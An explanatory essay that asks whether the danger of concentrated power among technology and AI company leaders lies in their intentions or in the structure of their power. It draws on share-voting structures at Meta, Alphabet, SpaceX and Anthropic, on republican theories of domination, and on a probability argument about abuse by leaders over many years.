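# Concentrated power in technology leaders: does the danger lie in their intentions or in the structure of their power?

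## What power do technology leaders hold, and what is the disagreement about?

A small number of people run the companies that train the most capable AI models and operate the largest digital platforms. Mark Zuckerberg heads Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the votes at Alphabet, which owns Google and the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, co-founded by Demis Hassabis. Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which now includes the social network X and the AI company xAI. Dario Amodei is chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Their decisions about what to build, sell or forbid affect billions of people, very few of whom have any say in them.

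Critics and defenders of this arrangement disagree about where its danger lies. Some think it depends on whether the leaders mean well and will continue to. Others think it lies in the positions they hold, and would exist even if better people held them.

### Power, intentions and checks

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, borrow their definition of power from the sociologist Max Weber. Power is an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours", even if others resist. Power is concentrated when a small number of people can decide matters that affect very many others.

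A small example illustrates the remaining terms. A café manager who draws up the weekly rota for ten staff has power over their evenings and their pay. Her intentions are her aims and dispositions, including dispositions that show only under strain. For instance, a manager who shares out the weekend shifts fairly in a good year may start to favour her friends when the owner cuts hours.

The structure of her power is a separate matter, covering what the post allows her to do, who can stop or replace her, and what pressures anyone in the job would face. A check is another person's real ability to see, block, reverse or punish a decision. For example, an owner acts as a check by reading the rotas and correcting unfair ones. A complaints box is not a check if nobody opens it. Without an effective check, her power is unchecked even in a week when she uses it well.

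She abuses her power if she uses it against her staff's interests or rights for her own ends, for instance by giving the worst shifts to a waiter who refused to lend her money. If she ruins his week by planning the rota carelessly, she harms him but does not abuse her power.

### Three meanings of "structure"

People who locate the danger in structure do not all mean the same thing by the word, and much confusion follows from this.

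They often mean power that nobody can check. The manager could punish the waiter and no one would stop her. Several arguments about technology leaders rest on this meaning. One is the philosophical claim that people are dominated if they depend on another's goodwill, however kind that person is. Another is the argument that even a small chance of abuse deserves attention if nobody could reverse the result. A third is the worry that AI will let leaders do without the employees whose refusal used to restrain them.

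People sometimes use "structure" to mean pressures that act on anyone in the position. If the café across the road stays open until midnight and customers follow, any manager will start scheduling late shifts. Oversight by the owner won't prevent this, because the owner wants the customers too. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology described similar pressure among AI developers, telling Pillay in *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today's AI Leaders* that teams had repeatedly had to "cut corners and skip steps" to launch before a competitor. Arguments about competitive pressure depend on this meaning of structure, as does the psychological claim that power changes whoever holds it.

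"Structure" can also refer to effects across a whole system that nobody chose. For example, every café on a street might end up staying open until midnight, leaving residents unable to sleep, though no manager intended to keep them awake. Stead and Hobbs describe a possible counterpart in AI, in which societies come to depend on AI systems because the alternatives have disappeared. Arguments that people might gradually lose influence without anyone taking it from them rest on such effects. A safeguard that stops an abusive leader may not prevent these effects, because there is no single decision to block.

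### Votes that outweigh ownership

Share registers provide the most exact evidence about who can overrule a technology leader. In many companies one share carries one vote, so control follows ownership. Michelotti (2025), in *Concentration of Power in the Broligarch Era*, points out that Amazon and Apple work this way. Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, had 10.8 per cent of its stock and no extra votes. A dual-class company also issues shares with extra votes, which usually stay with the founders. In an older example of this structure, the Ford family still has about 40 per cent of the votes at Ford with less than 2 per cent of the stock.

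Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026) reports that on 1 April 2026 the company had about 2.2 billion Class A shares with one vote each and 342 million Class B shares with ten votes each. Zuckerberg held nearly all the Class B shares, which gave him 3.42 billion of the 5.62 billion votes, or 60.8 per cent. Railpen's *Pre-declaration* (2026), a pension investor's notice of how it would vote, puts his economic interest in the company at roughly 13 per cent. Two proposals on Meta's share structure failed in 2025, although by Railpen's analysis both probably won a majority of the independent shareholders. Meta's board says the structure lets it and the management focus on the long term.

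At Alphabet, Page has 27.4 per cent of the votes and Brin 25.3 per cent, according to Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). Together they hold a majority, so they decide the outcome when they agree. In June 2026 other investors proposed a move to one share, one vote, and the motion received 31 per cent of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the ballot, estimates that support would have been 96 per cent without the ten-vote shares. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that all those shares were voted against the motion. Excluding only Page's and Brin's votes, and assuming both opposed the motion, puts support among everyone else at nearly 79 per cent.

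Musk's hold on SpaceX is tighter. Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026) reported that he held 85.1 per cent of the votes in May 2026, shortly before the company went public. Fortune (2026) reported that an amended filing put his share after the offering at about 82.4 per cent, enough to elect or remove a majority of the board. Only the Class B shareholders can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and he controls their votes. Fortune (2026) also described a letter in which overseers of several investment funds objected that he could lose the job only by voting against himself.

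Anthropic divides control more unusually. It listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 after raising $81.3 billion in the largest offering on record, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). Three months earlier, Amodei owned only about 2 per cent of the company (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders*). Anthropic then created a single Class F share, which carries 50.1 per cent of the general shareholder vote and no claim on profits. Seven co-founders own the company that holds this share, and any four of them can decide how to vote it (Wise, 2026, *Anthropic IPO Live*).

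Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports two limits on the founders' share. If most of the founders cannot agree, its votes are cast in proportion to the public's, and it lapses if the number of remaining founders stays below three for 90 days. More importantly, the general vote fills only three of the seven board seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of up to five trustees who appoint their own successors, elects the other four, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Whether such bodies can bind founders in a dispute has to be judged from past disputes. Ordinary shareholders split the remaining 49.9 per cent of the general vote, and the company warns them in its filing that they generally cannot affect the outcome "regardless of how they vote". Amazon and Google, with 14.6 and 13.4 per cent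 of the stock, have no general vote at all.

Founder control is becoming more common, and some evidence supports it. Lichtenberg cites figures compiled by the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41 per cent of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10 per cent over the previous four and a half decades. Technology companies that listed with dual-class shares since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4. Tian (2026), in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play*, credits such shares with protecting decade-long bets at Alphabet that paid off, but also finds many cases where they entrenched failure. Railpen cites research in which the early advantages fade quickly. All of this evidence concerns what shareholders gain or lose,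 and has little bearing on how founder control affects users or people who never bought a share.

Shareholders who cannot outvote a founder may still be able to sue. Renta (2025), writing for the campaign group Americans for Financial Reform, argues in *Who Will Control AI?* that this check is weakening too. Delaware has made it easier for insiders to avoid scrutiny of deals in which they have a conflict of interest, and Texas now allows companies to block suits by shareholders who own too little stock.

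### Models, computing capacity and reach

Votes settle who commands a company. How much the company can do to everyone else depends on what it controls.

A frontier AI company trains some of the most capable models in existence, and its training choices shape what those models will help with, what they will refuse and whose instructions take priority. Stead and Hobbs consider the possibility that someone could make such systems loyal to a particular person or group. The company also decides who may use its strongest models and when. If its models were far ahead of all others, control over access alone would give it great power.

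Few companies have much of the computing capacity needed to train and run these models. Stead and Hobbs report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Nvidia accounted for 83 per cent of AI chip sales by value in the first quarter of 2026, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors.

Even a frontier company can therefore depend on others. Axios reports that Anthropic has a contract worth $1.25 billion a month for computing from SpaceX, which owns a rival developer. Contracts give Anthropic's suppliers rights over financing, delivery milestones and unpaid rent that their non-voting shares do not. Zinner cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to apply pressure. Still, a table of shareholder votes leaves out the power these rights give suppliers.

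Technology leaders also have power because their products reach so many people. Meta counted 3.58 billion people a day across its apps in December 2025, and ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each have more than a billion users. At that scale, a minor setting can matter a great deal. For example, if a chatbot has a billion users and a change in how it handles political questions alters the opinion of one in a thousand, that change affects the opinions of a million people.

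These powers have limits. Michelotti, a severe critic of the founders, grants that technology companies have changed their behaviour under public pressure, which she says advertisers, employees, the press and regulators can all apply. Stead and Hobbs point out that leaders have also needed the cooperation of boards and senior executives. The dispute is about whether such restraints are enough.

### What the leaders say about their own position

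Some of these leaders have expressed unease about their own positions. In January 2026 Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on the dangers of powerful AI, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* excerpted. After discussing authoritarian governments, he called AI companies "the next tier of risk" and admitted that this was "somewhat awkward" to write as the head of one. His reasons were that the companies have datacentres and expertise, control frontier models, and are in daily contact with enormous numbers of users, whom they could in principle "brainwash". He also described AI as "such a glittering prize" that civilisation would find it very hard to restrain, a pressure that affects everyone in the industry, whatever their character.

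The month after, Amodei spoke of "a certain randomness" in who ends up leading these companies, and said that power had concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident" (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). When a television interviewer asked him in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one." Hassabis said in February 2025 that the people leading the technology carried a huge amount of responsibility, "probably too much", and that society needed to think about what governing bodies it wanted. Pillay quotes Hassabis alongside Zuckerberg, who argued that AI is safest when it is "pretty equally distributed". Zuckerberg was talking about openly released models, and he still holds voting control of Meta.

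It is hard to know how much weight to give such remarks. A leader who volunteers that his own company is a danger seems less likely to be plotting to exploit it, but the admission gives nobody else the means to stop him. Eight months after Amodei called himself uncomfortable with the concentration of power, Anthropic filed for the share that gives its founders 50.1 per cent of the general vote. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the purpose was to help insulate them from outside shareholder pressure. Some readers will see a contradiction here, and others will see a conscientious group protecting its mission from investors who care mainly about returns.

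### The two positions

The second reader thinks that intentions are what matter. The same power can be used to spread a medicine or a lie. Nobody can write rules for every case, especially when the technology changes this quickly, so much will always depend on the judgement of whoever is in charge. Boards and regulators are made up of people too, and can make matters worse if their aims are bad. Since somebody will lead these companies, on this view it is far better that the leaders be careful and public-spirited, and that they have enough control to resist those who are not. Wise quotes a phrase from Anthropic's prospectus that expresses this idea, describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

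Those who stress structure reply that nobody can know a leader's intentions well enough to rely on them when so much is at stake. Good values may give way under pressure, and the leader may change or hand over to a successor nobody vetted. Competition may also push a good leader to act as a bad one would. People who cannot contest the decisions their lives depend on are vulnerable even when those decisions go their way, so they need the protection of someone who can say no to the leader.

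The disagreement is often sharpest when someone hears that Zuckerberg has 60.8 per cent of the votes at Meta, or that four people can direct Anthropic's founder share, and says, "I doubt they would abuse it." Those who see the danger in the structure of power accept that this doubt may be well founded but deny that it settles the matter, because it is only an estimate of how likely these particular people are to do one kind of wrong. It leaves open how much damage would follow if the estimate were mistaken, who will hold the power in twenty years, and what harm might occur without any abuse. They also object that nobody should have to rely on such an estimate. Those who see the danger in leaders' intentions answer that every arrangement relies on one somewhere, since a person with the power to stop a leader must also be someone we doubt would abuse it.

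## Can a well-meaning leader still dominate others?

The objection that nobody should have to rely on a powerful person's goodwill is much older than the technology industry. It comes from the republican tradition in political philosophy (unrelated to the American party), which holds that people are free only when they have no master, not even a kind one.

### The kindly master

The idea began with slavery in Rome. A free citizen, or *liber*, was under no one's private control, while a slave lived under a *dominus*, or master. The philosopher Philip Pettit, the idea's leading modern defender, explains in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024) that the Romans thought a slave was unfree even if the master was kind. Machiavelli and the English and American opponents of royal power later took up the idea. According to Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025), early feminists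 such as Mary Astell and Mary Wollstonecraft used it to challenge the power of husbands. In the late twentieth century, the historian Quentin Skinner recovered this tradition, stressing that people under arbitrary power depend on their ruler's goodwill for whatever liberty they enjoy. Pettit built it into a systematic theory.

*Freedom as Antipower* (Pettit, 1996) gives the three-part definition that most later writers start from. One person dominates another to the extent that he has the capacity to interfere, with impunity and at will, in certain choices open to the other.

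A kind master who has never given his slave an unwelcome order still has the capacity to interfere, since he could beat the slave, sell him or lock him in. He could do so with impunity, because no court would punish him, and at will, because he need not consider anyone else's wishes. His power also covers nearly all of the slave's choices, including where to live, what work to do and whom to marry. He therefore meets all three parts of the definition without ever having interfered.

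Pettit, quoted in Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), argues that conscience is not a check on a person with power over others. Someone who thinks it wrong to interfere may still do it out of weakness or malice, so domination "can only be contained by external checks". The only internal barrier Pettit accepts is one that makes a person truly unable to interfere, such as a phobia.

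Pettit changed his wording from "at will and with impunity" to "arbitrary", and then to "uncontrolled". The newest term makes it easier to see why some interference does not dominate. Suppose a man who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise to return it only at a day's notice. When he asks for the key and she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice, but on terms he set. If she instead makes him wait because he has annoyed her, she dominates him.

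### An open door with a doorkeeper

The main rival to this theory holds that freedom means non-interference. Its best-known defender, Isaiah Berlin, described this kind of liberty as being able to act "unobstructed by others". On this view, a power that nobody uses doesn't reduce anyone's freedom.

Pettit's case against Berlin extends Berlin's own argument against Thomas Hobbes, who held that people are unfree only when something stops them doing what they want. Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to enjoy prison. He concluded that a choice is free only if every door is open, including the doors a person doesn't want to go through. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any door whenever he likes. Even when all the doors are open, people go through them only with his permission. Pettit argues that if a prisoner cannot become free by changing his own wishes,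 people cannot become free by improving the doorkeeper's mood or, as Pettit puts it, "by cozying up to the powerful and keeping them sweet".

Suppose a translator finds nearly all her clients through a social network. Its owner could close her account, and nobody would stop or punish him, but he never does. For Berlin, she is free to post, and the owner would take that freedom away only by actually closing her account. Pettit would say she is already less than free, because she can post only as long as the owner chooses to let her.

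The owner could also interfere without closing the account. Pettit lists three ways to interfere with a person's option: removing it, penalising it, and misleading the person about it. The owner could penalise posts that mention a rival network by showing them to fewer people. He could also let the translator believe that clients were seeing her posts when they were not. She might never find out, so she cannot be sure that he isn't using his power.

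By Pettit's rough test, people have enough protection if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to be fearful or deferential because of another's power to interfere. The test depends on whether they have such a reason, not on how they feel. A translator who fearlessly mocks the owner is still dominated if he could ruin her for it, but shyness around him would not by itself mean that she was dominated.

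By this definition, some platform owners dominate more than others, depending partly on how difficult or risky it would be for them to interfere and how important the affected choices are. Pettit is most concerned with basic liberties such as speech, association and the freedom to change jobs. An app's power to pick the next song hardly matters by comparison. Domination also depends on how easily people can leave. If the translator could move all her clients to another network in an afternoon, the owner would have little power over her. Meta's other shareholders cannot outvote Zuckerberg, who holds a majority of the votes, but whether a court, a regulator or a public outcry could protect a particular user depends on the facts of the case.

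Pettit's modern example is an employer who can legally fire staff at will. He adds that people with such power may wish they did not have it, but that this changes nothing for those who depend on them. If he is right, Amodei's stated discomfort with the concentration of power may be sincere and still do nothing for anyone subject to that power.

### Technology companies as masters

Several writers have applied the idea to technology companies, with uneven success. Hamilton argues that the algorithms behind online advertising and social media already dominate their users. He gives the example of a man who shops for an engagement ring in a private browser window because he fears advertisements on other devices will give away the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has changed his behaviour because of a system he cannot hold to account.

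This example is weak because no one at the advertising company is trying to spoil a proposal, and Hamilton accepts that accidental interference is not an injustice, as when someone unknowingly takes another passenger's favourite seat on the train. His argument about politics is stronger because it concerns identifiable people whose power affects choices that matter to everyone. Technology executives can influence elections, and national governments struggle to hold them to account because the companies work across borders and change their products quickly.

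Hamilton also considers whether software could reduce domination. Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram have argued that it could, because an algorithm has no will of its own and leaves less room for an official's moods and prejudices. But they add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers need a way to challenge the results, or the software may simply carry out its makers' wishes. To find out who dominates the customers, we would have to ask who controls the algorithm and whether anyone can make them change it.

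Some people cannot avoid dealing with a technology company. Taylor (2021), in *Public Actors Without Public Values*, describes a South African firm, Cash Paymaster Services, that distributed welfare payments. It used recipients' data to create a market in which its sister companies sold them products and took the money directly from their welfare accounts. The firm kept its contract even after a court case exposed corrupt practices, because the payments could not continue without the firm. Taylor sees in this case the three marks of domination that the philosopher Frank Lovett identified: dependence, arbitrariness and an imbalance of power.

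The firm actually exploited people, so anyone who values non-interference would condemn it too. Another of Taylor's cases separates the two views better. In 2020 Google and Apple, whose operating systems ran on almost all the world's smartphones, built a shared service for apps that traced contacts between people during the Covid-19 pandemic. They were trying to help in an emergency, but their success in selling phones and software had given them a large say in public health, where neither voters nor epidemiologists had chosen them. Taylor argues that when companies act on whole populations, we should ask what entitles them to act, as we would of a government, as well as whether they obey the law.

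Other republicans, known as radical republicans, think this focus on particular companies is too narrow. Alex Gourevitch points out that workers who own no land or machinery can leave any one employer but must still work for another. He argues that they are dominated by the system that leaves them no alternative, even if no single boss has much power over them. Similarly, the translator might be free to leave her network but still need to be on one like it. Radical republicans therefore doubt that a right to leave or a consent box offers much protection.

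Pettit agrees that such arrangements matter, but mainly because they put some people at the mercy of others. He resists calling every impersonal constraint domination, since that would give us reason to regulate unplanned changes in our language. His narrower use of the word also has a practical advantage, because every case of domination then involves someone whose power could be limited by checks.

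### Does only the chance of interference matter?

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the theory of freedom as non-interference and deny that it overlooks unused power. Carter's *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) considers how this theory and the theory of freedom as non-domination might reach the same judgements about who is free, despite defining freedom differently.

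One reason is that freedom includes being able to combine options. The translator can criticise the owner today or look for clients on his network next month, but she cannot do both if he would close her account in revenge. She has lost that combination before he has done anything. The other reason is that threats to freedom vary in probability. Someone at the mercy of a powerful person is usually more likely to suffer interference than someone who is not, because moods change and owners sell up or die. Carter and Shnayderman (2018) argue in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”* that this is enough to explain why life under a master is precarious and frightening.

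The theories then differ only over a master who is extremely unlikely ever to interfere, to sell the slave, or to die without arranging for the slave's freedom. Carter and Shnayderman call this scenario "mind-bogglingly unrealistic", but accept that a slave in that position could be virtually as free as anyone else. In practice, the two sides can often agree. Kramer holds that the best way to prevent the use of oppressive powers is usually to "minimize the accumulation of such powers in the first place".

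Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if the mere possibility of interference makes people unfree, then nobody is free. They imagine a man called Mark, whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife while he sleeps. She has no wish to, but a kindly master has no wish to hurt his slave either. Their main target is a theory by Christian List and Laura Valentini, which drops the requirement that the interference be arbitrary. Pettit can reply that Mark's wife could not stab him with impunity, because she would face prosecution. Carter and Shnayderman accept this, but point out that some group could seize the state and then do as it liked. If that possibility counts, they say, even citizens of a well-run republic are unfree.

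Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reject the charge that republicans ignore probability. The chance that a powerful person will interfere depends on how likely he is to want to, and on how likely he is to succeed if he does. A kind heart makes him less likely to want to interfere, while courts and rival powers make him less likely to succeed. Carter and Kramer count both effects towards freedom, but Lovett and Pettit count only the second as protection. They accept that no society can reduce the chance of success to zero, and ask for enough protection that people have no good reason to fear or flatter one another.

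This is a good answer to the charge that republicans demand the impossible, but it does not explain why good intentions should count for nothing. Carter and Shnayderman give an example that makes that claim hard to accept. The Patriot Act gave the American government sweeping powers over everyone in the country, but a white Christian insurance worker in rural South Dakota was much less likely to suffer from them than a Muslim student from Pakistan studying nuclear physics. A theory of freedom should account for that difference. Similarly, a platform owner's unused power is a greater threat to a dissident than to someone who posts holiday photographs.

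In recent work, Pettit partly allows for this by saying that domination may vary with how congenial the powerful person would find interfering. If so, an owner who would hate to silence his critics has somewhat less dominating power than one who would enjoy it. This is a larger concession than it may appear, because a leader's character then affects how much he dominates others. What remains of the original claim is that good character does not end the domination unless it makes him practically incapable of interfering.

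*Freedom and Actual Interference* (Goldwater, 2020) defends non-interference in a different way. Prison walls interfere with a prisoner even when he sits still, because they limit what he could do. Laws do the same to people who never break them. Goldwater argues that slavery also interferes in this way, so the slave with a non-interfering master, on whom Pettit's argument relies, could not exist.

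If Goldwater is right, we can condemn all slavery without accepting Pettit's theory, and the comparison between slaves and users of technology becomes less persuasive. The law stopped slaves from leaving, but no law requires the translator to stay on her network. Those who think a platform owner dominates her should argue from her actual dependence and lack of protection rather than compare her to a slave.

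### Could a crowd dominate everyone?

Simpson objects that republican freedom is impossible for anyone who lives among other people. He imagines a slave with three masters, any two of whom could interfere together, though none could alone. If one is hostile and the other two are kind, the slave depends on each of the kind masters not to change sides. If all three are kind, the slave still has reason to flatter them, and only their goodwill protects him. Simpson argues that, by Pettit's standard, the slave is dominated in this case too.

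We are all in a similar position, because the people around us could always combine against us. The customers in a café could decide to throw out a stranger, and perhaps only their decency prevents it. Republicans cannot easily reply that such groups have no power until they organise, because they also say that citizens control their government by being able to rise up against it. If an unorganised public has that power, it could also crush any individual, and if it does not, the government dominates everyone. Simpson concludes that freedom depends on civic virtue, which means we cannot avoid relying on other people's good character.

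Lovett and Pettit reply that many potential groups do not yet have the ability to act. They give the example of a woman who runs through a park each evening. Any two of her neighbours could attack her together, but only if both wanted to, each knew that the other wanted to, and they shared a plan. Without that knowledge and a plan, they have no power over her, and in a decent society it would be risky for one even to suggest an attack to the other. By contrast, the white customers in a café in the American South in the early twentieth century all knew that if one of them told a black customer to leave, the others would help to enforce it. They dominated him even if nobody said a word. Lovett and Pettit call such a group a capable team because it needs only a shared wish in order to act.

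The distinction is convincing for strangers in a park, but less so for Simpson's three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear two masters who could easily agree on a plan, but they still deny that he is dominated, which seems little comfort to him.

The distinction is more useful when applied to technology companies. Page and Brin, who control Alphabet only when they vote together, are much like two of Simpson's masters. They know each other's position, and a shareholder meeting gives them an obvious way to act. The same goes for any four of Anthropic's co-founders. These groups are capable teams on matters their votes can decide. A platform's billion users may in principle be stronger than its founders, because they could ruin it by leaving on the same day, but they are unorganised, with no plan and no way of knowing who would join them.

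Simpson is still right that every check on power is made up of people. A court can protect the translator only if its judges are willing to do their job. But she is safer with a court than without one, because she would be harmed only if the owner turned against her and the judges also failed her. Republicans can accept that freedom needs some civic virtue and still object to making it depend on one person's virtue.

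### Domination or inferiority

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at the University of California, Berkeley, agrees that something is wrong between the kindly master and the slave, but explains it differently. According to a 2024 review of his book *The Pecking Order* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he thinks people have a claim against being placed beneath others in a hierarchy of power, authority or regard. He told Rorotoko, a site where authors discuss their books, that this too is a kind of liberty, which consists in "having no other individual as master".

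Kolodny, in *Replies*, calls the concern about domination an "unstable amalgam" of a wish for protection against interference and an objection to social hierarchy. Separating the two helps explain why the earlier objections have force. If we want protection, it seems reasonable to ask how likely interference is, as Carter and Kramer do. An objection to hierarchy gives us no reason to worry that strangers in a café might gang up on us, because they are not ordinarily our superiors.

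Some republicans have moved in this direction themselves. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that the bare capacity to interfere is far too broad a test. A mugger in a park has that capacity for a few minutes, while a master has it because of his lasting place in society. Gädeke wants to reserve the word "domination" for the master's kind of power. Kolodny replies that she is really describing inferiority.

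The difference matters when we ask who has wronged whom. Kolodny objects to one person standing above another, so his complaint seems to fit a company controlled by one founder better than one whose many shareholders could dismiss its chief executive. Users of the second company's products might be just as exposed to its decisions, but it would be harder to name anyone as their master.

Kolodny may also leave more room for good intentions. Lovett and Pettit cite an earlier article in which he suggests that there may be no objectionable hierarchy if the powerful are "resolutely disposed to refrain" from using their power. They reject this because the disposition is still only the powerful person's own. If Kolodny is right, a leader with firm enough principles might not be anyone's master, but the people below could hardly tell such a leader from one whose principles had never been severely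 tested.

Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, takes up Kolodny's challenge and continues to describe the loss as one of freedom, presenting the republican view that any degree of domination makes a person less free. Pettit and Kolodny are closer than their vocabulary suggests, because Pettit already defines a free person as someone who has equal standing with others, which allows for differences in wealth but rules out having a master. Both would say that the translator has a complaint against an arrangement that leaves her at the owner's mercy, however well he behaves.

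### A wrong without a forecast

The objections narrow the claim suggested by the story of the kindly master. Good character can reduce domination somewhat, and the mere possibility of harm does not prove that someone is dominated. But if one person can decide important matters in another's life, nobody can stop or punish him, and the other person cannot easily leave, she already has a complaint about her position, even if he never harms her.

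Saying that a leader dominates others need not be an accusation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that dominated people may have cause to resent the institutions that make domination possible. Responsibility can also be spread widely. Lovett and Pettit observe that employers who refused to hire women made wives more dependent on their husbands, including husbands who meant well. Similarly, legislators and investors may share responsibility for a founder's unchecked power.

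The complaint is also different from a prediction of disaster. The translator can agree that the owner will almost certainly never silence her, and still object that whether she is silenced is up to him. Her objection also gives us no reason to expect a catastrophe. Someone who fears that a technology leader will cause a disaster has to show how likely it is and how bad it would be, and a theory of domination can't establish either.

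We therefore need different evidence for each concern. If the owner behaves well for twenty years, we have reason to expect he will continue to, but the translator still depends on his goodwill. If she gains the right to appeal to an independent body that can reinstate her account, she depends on his goodwill less, even if she never appeals.

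## If abuse seems unlikely, is that enough reassurance?

People who doubt that a technology leader would abuse his power are making a forecast, and it may well be correct. The translator's complaint is not a forecast, because she already depends on the platform owner's goodwill. Many critics of concentrated power also doubt that abuse is likely. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, calls many leaders of frontier AI companies thoughtful and serious, but adds that "good intentions are not a governance system". Whether the forecast is reassuring enough depends on how much it covers and what would happen if it were wrong.

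### One person, this year

Doubting that a particular leader would abuse his power is a judgement about one person as he is now, based on what the public can see of him, which is mostly interviews, company filings and the occasional leak. The risk comes from everyone who holds a post like his, including people who will take over years from now. Zuckerberg is 42 and could control Meta for another thirty years, and nobody can say much about the character of whoever comes after him.

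Successors may also be worse than average. *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (Brennan and Buchanan, 1985) compares political office to a monopoly sold at auction. Whoever plans to exploit the monopoly most will probably bid highest, because it is worth most to them. In the same way, powerful posts tend to go to those who care most about having power, while people with milder ambitions drop out. The paper offers no data for this argument. The argument fits founders poorly, since many of them started their companies before anyone knew how powerful they would become, but it could well describe a struggle to succeed them.

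### Small risks over many years

A risk that looks negligible for one leader in one year can become large across several leaders and decades. Suppose each leader has the same chance, *p*, of seriously abusing power in any given year, whatever happened in earlier years and whatever the others do. His chance of getting through the year without doing so is 1 − *p*. For *n* leaders over *t* years, we multiply that figure by itself once for every leader in every year, and subtract the result from 1 to find the chance of at least one abuse:

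1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n*·*t*)

Five leaders over 20 years make 100 leader-years. If the chance of abuse in each leader-year is 1 per cent, the chance of no abuse in all 100 is about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one abuse is about 63 per cent. If the yearly chance is 0.1 per cent, the chance of at least one abuse is about 10 per cent. These figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the real yearly chance. But an observer could be 99 per cent sure that a given leader will behave well this year, and at that level of risk, abuse by at least one of the five over 20 years would still be more likely than not.

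The formula treats each year's risk as independent, but an honest leader usually stays honest from one year to the next. Suppose that one potential leader in ten carries a 5 per cent risk of abuse each year and the other nine carry none. The average starting risk is 0.5 per cent. If we apply that average to each of five leaders every year for 20 years, the formula gives a risk of about 39 per cent.

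The chance of abuse is lower if the risk belongs to particular people. A dangerous leader has a 64 per cent chance of abusing power at some point in 20 years, but only one leader in ten is dangerous, so the chance for a leader picked at random is 6.4 per cent. With five such leaders, the chance that at least one abuses power is about 28 per cent. This figure is lower because there is a 59 per cent chance that none of the five is dangerous, in which case more time adds no risk.

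Those who stress intentions therefore have a point. If character lasts, the simple formula exaggerates the danger, and it matters a great deal who is in charge. But succession weakens this point. If each post changes hands every five years and each newcomer again has a one in ten chance of being dangerous, the total risk rises to about 37 per cent, nearly what we get by spreading the risk evenly. The calculation also assumes that the nine harmless people stay harmless once they have power.

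The leaders may not act independently either. If all five faced the same temptation at once, they would be more likely to give in together. That could lower the chance that at least one of them abuses power in a given period, but it could also make any abuse worse, because no rival would be left to object.

### Planning for knaves

Writers on constitutions have long advised planning for rulers who are worse than we expect. In his eighteenth-century essay *Of the Independency of Parliament*, Hume endorses the maxim that "every man ought to be supposed a knave" when we design the checks on a government. Otherwise our only protection is the goodwill of our rulers, which he regards as "no security at all". He does not believe that everyone is a knave, and finds it strange that a maxim should be true in politics but "false in fact".

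He explained this partly by arguing that honour restrains people less when they act as a party, because each member can count on his own side to approve of whatever helps it. By this reasoning, decent co-founders who vote together might do things for their company that none of them would do for himself.

Hume also saw why it is hard to decide how much power one person should have. A monarch may be ambitious or modest, able or dull, so the same power may be too great for one monarch and too small for another. The members of a large assembly vary too, but one assembly is much like the next in ability and virtue. A company controlled by a single founder has the same problem as a monarchy, because the freedom that suits a careful founder may be far too much for a reckless successor.

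In *The Federalist 51* (1788), part of the campaign to ratify the American constitution, Madison developed a method for dealing with such uncertainty. He wrote, "If men were angels, no government would be necessary." He thought elections were the main control on a government but wanted "auxiliary precautions" as well. He proposed giving the members of each branch both the legal means and a personal motive to resist the others, so that rival interests would make up for "the defect of better motives". For example, a senator who only wants to protect his own influence will still resist a president who tries to take over the senate's powers. Madison said people used the same policy in private affairs.

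Checks on power work only if the people who apply them do not owe their positions to the person they check. Madison wanted the members of each branch of government to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the others. By that standard, SpaceX's board is a weak check on Musk even if every director is honest, because he has the votes to remove most of them.

The historian Lord Acton was arguing about how to write history in his April 1887 letter on power, printed in the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, though people often quote it as a prediction. His fellow historian Mandell Creighton wanted to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton replied that any presumption should run against the powerful, "increasing as the power increases", because the law had not held them responsible and historians had to do so instead.

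Acton supported this with examples, such as a report that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. He did not count the rulers who behaved well, so we cannot estimate from his letter how often powerful people do wrong. The letter still gives a reason to place the burden of proof on them, and that reason applies to any leader whom no court or board can hold to account.

Brennan and Buchanan explain why someone might plan for knaves without expecting to meet one. They imagine a woman who must pay a builder a large sum before he starts on her house. She asks about his reputation, and would not hire him if she thought he was likely to cheat. She may still ask a lawyer to draw up a contract, and the lawyer will write it as if the builder were a rogue, because the contract is meant to protect her if he turns out to be one. Her belief that he is unlikely to cheat is no reason to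 go without it.

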